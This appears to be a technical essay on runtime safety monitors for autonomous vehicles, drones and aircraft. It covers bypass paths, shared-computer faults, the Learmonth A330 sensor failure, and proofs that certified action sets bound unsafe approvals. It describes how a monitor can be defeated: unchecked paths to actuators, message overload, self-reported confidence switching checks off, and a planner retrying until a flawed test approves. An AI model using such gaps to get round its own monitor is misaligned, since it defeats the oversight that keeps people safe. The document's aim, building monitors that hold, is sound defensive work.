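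Where accidents are frequent enough, accident records give the most direct evidence of whether a monitor prevents them. A fleet that had been losing an average of one aircraft a year to ground collisions would have only a 5 per cent chance of going three years without one if nothing had changed. Comparing aircraft with and without the monitor over the same years would also account for changes in training and missions. For an airliner failure that nobody expects in the life of the fleet, there will be no such record, so the case for the monitor has to rest on replayed incidents and tests of the response.

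## Whether the guarantee holds whatever the monitored system does

One intended benefit of a monitor is that developers can retrain or replace the operational system and keep the same safety argument, because the argument rests on the monitor, its sensors and the backup. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) try to state exactly when this is possible, and they believe they are the first to do so.

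The idea comes from computer security. A security kernel is a small piece of software that controls all access to protected data, and its designers assume that an adversary wrote everything else. Rushby (1989), in *Kernels for Safety?*, asked whether the same structure could make a system safe, and concluded that a kernel can guarantee that certain forbidden actions never happen. Blocking bad commands does not ensure that the system issues good ones.

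*A Safety Kernel For Traffic Light Control* (Ammann, 1994) applies two conditions set by Rushby to a real traffic light standard. The kernel must control every quantity in the safety property, and the property must hold throughout any sequence of operations by the kernel or other software.

One safety property of traffic lights is that at least one of any two conflicting directions has a red light. A kernel inside the controller can refuse any command that would violate this. But the kernel controls only the commands, so a short circuit can still turn on two conflicting green lamps even if every command was safe. Traffic lights therefore also have a separate hardware monitor, which detects conflicting signals whatever their cause and switches the lights to a flashing mode. The monitor has less information about the particular junction than the kernel does. It enforces only a general minimum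 of 2.6 seconds between the end of one green and the start of a conflicting one, so it will accept five seconds even if the traffic engineer has specified six. Ammann recommends having both the kernel and the monitor.

### No way around the monitor

Wan and colleagues assume that the operational system can reach the actuators only through the monitor. Even rare exceptions can invalidate a strong safety guarantee. If one command in 10,000 reaches the motors unchecked, and one command in 100 is unsafe, then at twenty commands a second an unsafe command bypasses the monitor about once every 14 hours, however good the monitor is.

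The monitor's own rules can also contain a bypass. Wan and colleagues give the example of a monitor that skips its check when the operational system reports high confidence. An overconfident neural network would then switch off its own monitor, much as the fuel computers on G-VATL kept the backup warning disabled by continuing to send data. The monitor can safely use information from the operational system if that information can only make it stricter. It can also use evidence it verifies itself, such as the signed lidar readings in Jackson and colleagues' certificates.

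### A monitor that shares a computer

In many early versions of Simplex, the monitor and the backup ran on the same computer as the unverified controller. Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues (2017), in *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance*, point out that this arrangement protects only against faults in the controller. All three programs depend on the operating system to schedule them, so if it crashes, the monitor and the backup can stop too.

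In *Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart*, Jagtap, Abdi and colleagues (2018) injected faults into the control computer of a small laboratory helicopter. They compared their own design, which restarts the whole computer after a fault, with two older forms of Simplex.

| Fault | Simplex on one computer | Monitor and backup on separate hardware | One computer with full restart |
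|---|---|---|---|
| Controller sends nothing, sends maximum voltage or degrades over time | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Another task uses too much processor time | Unsafe | Safe | Safe |
| Another task keeps a shared port locked | Unsafe | Safe | Safe |
| Operating system freezes | Unsafe | Safe | Safe |
| Computer reboots | Unsafe | Safe | Safe |

A small fault can break the guarantee. In the locked-port example, the monitor and the backup were working correctly, but an unrelated task was holding the serial port their commands had to pass through.

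The restart design relies on a watchdog, a hardware timer that restarts the computer unless the software resets it in time. Every 50 milliseconds, the decision logic records its verdict and the current cycle number. A short verified routine sends the command to the motors and resets the timer only if that number is up to date. If the decision logic or the backup has not run, the timer expires and the computer reloads all its software from read-only storage.

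The restart takes up to 250 milliseconds, during which the motors keep following the last command. So before approving a command, the decision logic checks that the helicopter would be in a recoverable state after 50 milliseconds if all goes well, and after 300 milliseconds if the computer restarts. The helicopter must stay safe throughout. Allowing for a restart makes the set of recoverable states smaller. For the car that had to raise its alarm 39.3 metres before an obstacle, a 250-millisecond restart would add 5 metres to that distance. Jagtap and colleagues' board originally took seconds to start, and a three-second restart would add 60 metres.

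Jagtap and colleagues assume that a fault can silence the monitor but cannot change its logic or output. If another program overwrote the monitor's memory so that it approved everything, the watchdog would not detect the fault. They suggest using hardware memory protection to prevent this. They also assume that the hardware is reliable and that no new fault occurs just after a restart, before the backup can act.

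Separate hardware removes the restart delay, but full isolation requires two boards. The cores of a single chip usually share so much that a fault in one can change the power and clock settings of all of them.

Even then, the operational system can overload a monitor by sending it too many messages. Casimiro, Gouveia and Rufino, in *Enforcing Timeliness and Safety in Mission-Critical Systems*, study a monitor that has to process its incoming messages and run its checks within a fixed period *D*. If it receives at most *N* messages per period, needs a time *m* for each and a time *p* for the checks, then it is on time as long as

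*N* × *m* + *p* ≤ *D*.

If each message takes 0.2 milliseconds to process, the checks take 10 milliseconds and the period is 50 milliseconds, the monitor can handle 200 messages per period, and any more could make the checks late. Casimiro and colleagues propose attaching a hardware observer to the computer's internal bus to count the messages and time each run. The observer only reads from the bus, so it doesn't slow the monitor down.

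### One faulty sensor unit near Learmonth

Abdi and colleagues also assume that faults do not alter sensor readings, but they can. On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 suddenly dived near Learmonth, Western Australia. According to ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the flight control computers commanded the dive because one of the aircraft's three air data units was sending false readings. People were thrown against the ceiling, and at least 119 of the 315 on board were injured, 12 of them seriously.

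The relevant readings were of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If it is too large, the wing stalls, so the computers push the nose down. The computers normally used the average of the values from units 1 and 2. If either value differed too much from the middle value of the three units, they ignored both and kept using the last good average for 1.2 seconds. Then they accepted the next pair of values without comparing them with the third.

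This dealt with a single false spike, but unit 1 produced two spikes 1.2 seconds apart. The first started the waiting period, and the second was present when that period ended. The computers averaged a false 50.6 degrees with a true 2.3, got about 26, and responded as if the aircraft were close to a stall. For nearly two seconds, the pilots' controls had no effect on the aircraft's pitch. Another check would have rejected unit 1 for the rest of the flight if a false value had lasted more than a second, but both spikes were shorter.

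Each flight control computer already had a monitor. A command channel calculated the orders, and a monitor channel with its own processor repeated the calculation and compared the results. Different teams had written the software for the two channels, but from the same specification. Since the flaw was in the specified algorithm, both channels calculated a dive. Their results differed slightly because they did not read the sensors at exactly the same moment, and this was enough to make the first computer hand over control of the elevators. The computer that took over used the same algorithm, and less than three minutes after the first dive it commanded a second, milder one.

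Littlewood and Rushby cite Learmonth as a case where sensor processing was a single point of failure in an otherwise diverse system. Such failures belong to M1, the term in their formulas for shared parts.

The design had gone through reviews, a safety assessment and simulations, none of which revealed the flaw. The flaw caused only one known upset in 28 million flight hours, or about 4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. The ATSB judged this rate acceptable for an event that injures people without endangering the aircraft. The same rate would be far too high for a catastrophic failure, for which the limit is 10⁻⁹ per hour.

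### Proposing until something passes

A monitor can have its own computer, good sensors and no bypass, and still give a guarantee that depends on the operational system. Some monitors test each proposed action statistically, for example by simulating it many times or asking a learned model to score it. Suppose such a test wrongly approves 5 per cent of unsafe proposals. A planner that gets a refusal usually tries something else. If all its proposals are unsafe and the test's errors are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* proposals passes is

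1 − 0.95*ᵏ*,

which is 0.40 after 10 tries and 0.92 after 50. The planner needn't be trying to deceive anyone, since generating many candidates and using one that passes is a normal way to plan.

If the test's mistakes are not independent, the chance could be lower or higher. If the test makes the same mistake on every proposal or on none, the chance stays at 0.05. If its mistakes never coincide, the chance reaches 0.50 after ten tries and certainty after twenty. To know which case applies, an assessor would have to study how the operational system generates its proposals, which the monitor was supposed to make unnecessary.

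Designers could limit the number of tries. With at most ten tries, and a 0.5 per cent chance of wrongly approving an unsafe proposal on each, the chance of approving any unsafe proposal is at most 5 per cent, however the errors are related. But a higher limit requires a stricter test. To stay within 5 per cent over 1,000 tries, the test could wrongly approve at most one unsafe proposal in 20,000.

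### Certifying a whole set of actions

Wan and colleagues' remedy works for any number of tries. The monitor determines a set of acceptable actions before it checks any proposal, and the system carries out a proposal only if it is in the set. An action is "viable" if it keeps the system safe and leaves the backup able to take over. The monitor makes an error if the set contains any action that isn't viable.

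For instance, a car's monitor might estimate the distance to an obstacle and certify every speed up to 15 m/s. If the estimate is right, all these speeds are viable, and the monitor won't approve a dangerous one however many proposals the operational system makes. If the monitor has overestimated the distance, some of the speeds may be too high. But this is a single error, and its probability doesn't grow with the number of proposals.

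Wan and colleagues prove that, for any one decision,

the highest probability, over all possible operational systems, of carrying out a nonviable proposal = P(the certified set contains a nonviable action).

The left-hand side cannot be larger than the right, because the system carries out only proposals that are in the set, so if every action in the set is viable, every action it carries out is viable too. The left-hand side cannot be smaller either, because if the set contains a nonviable action, some conceivable operational system would propose that action, and the guarantee has to cover all operational systems. A reliable set is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a bound on unsafe approvals that does not depend on which system makes the proposals.

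"Necessary" is a strong word here because the proof allows for an operational system that knows the true state of the world and every error the monitor has made, which no real planner does. A monitor that tests proposals one by one might be good enough for a particular planner, but developers would have to show this again for each new planner.

To build such a set, the monitor computes which states are consistent with its sensor readings, and certifies only actions that are viable in all of them. A car's monitor that treats the obstacle as 2 metres nearer than measured does this. Wan and colleagues warn that it is easy to overestimate how reliable several measurements are together. If each of 13 quantities has a range that contains the true value 95 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, all 13 ranges are right together only 51 per cent of the time.

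### From safe approvals to a safe system

For a whole run of many decisions, Wan and colleagues derive the bound

P(the system becomes unsafe during the run) ≤ Γ + Σε + η.

Γ is the probability that the true state is ever outside the monitor's range of possible states. Each ε is the probability that, at one decision, the monitor certifies more than that range justifies. η is the probability that the design-time evidence fails, for example because the backup cannot do what its designers proved it could. If the monitor calculates the set with a correct, deterministic procedure, every ε is zero.

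Because Γ covers the whole run, assessors don't have to add up the chances of error for individual decisions. A monitor that makes twenty decisions a second makes 72,000 in an hour. If assessors knew only that each decision had a one in a million chance of error, adding these chances would give a bound of about 7 per cent on the chance of at least one error in an hour.

The bound is sufficient for safety, but Wan and colleagues note that a reliable set is not necessary, so an action without a certificate may still be harmless. They also take Γ and η as given, so the theorem is not evidence that the sensors are accurate, that the backup works or that the designers chose the right safety property. The theorem covers only one monitor on one path to the actuators. A system with several monitors guarding different actuators needs a new analysis.

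This bound has no term for the operational system, whereas Littlewood and Rushby's bound on missed alarms, M1 + FA × PB1, includes that system's failure rate, FA. Their bound can therefore change when developers replace the operational system, even if the monitor stays the same. With the values used earlier for the drone, their bound was 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. If a retrained autopilot would leave the permitted area once in 100 hours instead of once in 10,000, the bound rises to about 10⁻⁵ per hour.

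An assessor who assumes nothing about the autopilot has to allow for one that always triggers any fault in the monitor. The chance that the drone ever escapes through such a fault is then limited only by PB1, the probability that the monitor has one, which was one in a thousand. Wan and colleagues' formula doesn't avoid this, because it treats correct monitor code as a design obligation, and any doubt about the code has to be added to the bound. So the guarantee can hold whatever the operational system does, but it is then much weaker than the figures that made monitors attractive. To keep those figures, developers have to show that each new version's failure rate is no higher than the one in the argument. This is a modest claim, since about 30,000 failure-free hours give 95 per cent confidence for a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour.

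### States that the monitor cannot tell apart

Wan and colleagues' second theorem limits what any monitor can achieve with imperfect sensors. Take two possible states and an action that is viable in one but not in the other. A car can drive over a paper bag, for example, but not over a rock. The theorem states that

α + β + δ ≥ 1.

- α is the highest probability with which the monitor may certify a nonviable action when the object is a rock.
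- β is the highest probability with which it may refuse to let the car drive on when the object is a bag.
- δ measures how well the sensors distinguish the two. It is the largest difference, over all possible sets of readings, between the probability of getting such readings from a bag and from a rock. It is 0 if the readings are equally likely in both cases and 1 if they never overlap.

The proof starts with a bag ahead, where the monitor lets the car drive on with probability at least 1 − β. Replacing the bag with a rock changes the probability of any given set of readings by at most δ, so the monitor still lets the car drive on with probability at least 1 − β − δ. Letting the car drive on toward a rock is an error, and the probability of that error is at most α, so 1 − β − δ ≤ α.

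Suppose the monitor may wrongly approve driving on in at most 1 per cent of cases with a rock (α = 0.01).

| δ | Smallest share of bags for which the monitor must refuse |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 0.2 | 79% |
| 0.9 | 9% |
| 0.99 | 0% |

These are minimum values, and a real monitor may have to refuse more often. Suppose it has to tell an obstacle at 38 metres from one at 40, using a distance sensor whose errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 metre. Then δ is 0.68 and, by the theorem, the monitor must refuse at least 31 per cent of the harmless cases. Even the best possible test refuses 63 per cent. Averaging four independent readings raises δ to 0.95, and the best test then refuses only 5 per cent. But if the two states produce exactly the same readings, taking more readings doesn't help.

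Such a system can still be safe. Designers can keep the dangerous state from arising, as with a shuttle on a fenced track. The monitor can also allow only actions that are viable in both states, such as slowing down, and hand control to the backup if there are none. The theorem did not rule out a correct response near Learmonth. Two of the three units agreed on the true angle throughout, so the computers had enough information to reject the false one, but the algorithm did not use that information when it was needed.

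### Measuring whether the promise holds

Engineers can test most of these assumptions for a given system.

| Assumption | How it can fail | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Every command passes through the monitor | Another program can also drive the motors | Commands that arrive at the actuators without a matching approval |
| The monitor always runs in time | Frozen operating system, locked port, too many messages | Response to injected faults, and the duration of every run in service |
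| The true state is within the estimated range | Faulty shared sensor, unfamiliar conditions | Estimates compared with those of a better instrument |
| The backup works from every recoverable state | Worn brakes, wet road | Recoveries triggered on purpose near the edge of the recoverable set |
| The certified set contains only viable actions | Wrong model of the vehicle, proposals tested one by one | Whole sets compared with the true state in a simulator |

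The assumption about the estimated range is the most likely to fail when the operational system changes. Wan and colleagues point out that an error bound calibrated on recordings of one controller, as in the conformal method, does not necessarily hold for another. If new driving software follows other cars more closely or drives more at night, the old recordings may no longer represent its sensor errors, and the developers have to repeat the measurements. Bounds derived from physical limits on the sensor noise remain valid as long as those limits hold in the new conditions.

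Engineers can test whole sets of actions without running the operational system. In a simulator, where the true state is known, they can have the monitor certify a set and then check every action in it. If 3,000 randomly chosen situations produce no set with a nonviable action, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one set in 1,000 has one. The result stays valid after the operational system is retrained only if the new version gets into similar situations. To find out how much worse the monitor could perform, engineers can replace the operational system with a search program that steers towards situations in which the monitor certifies nonviable actions.
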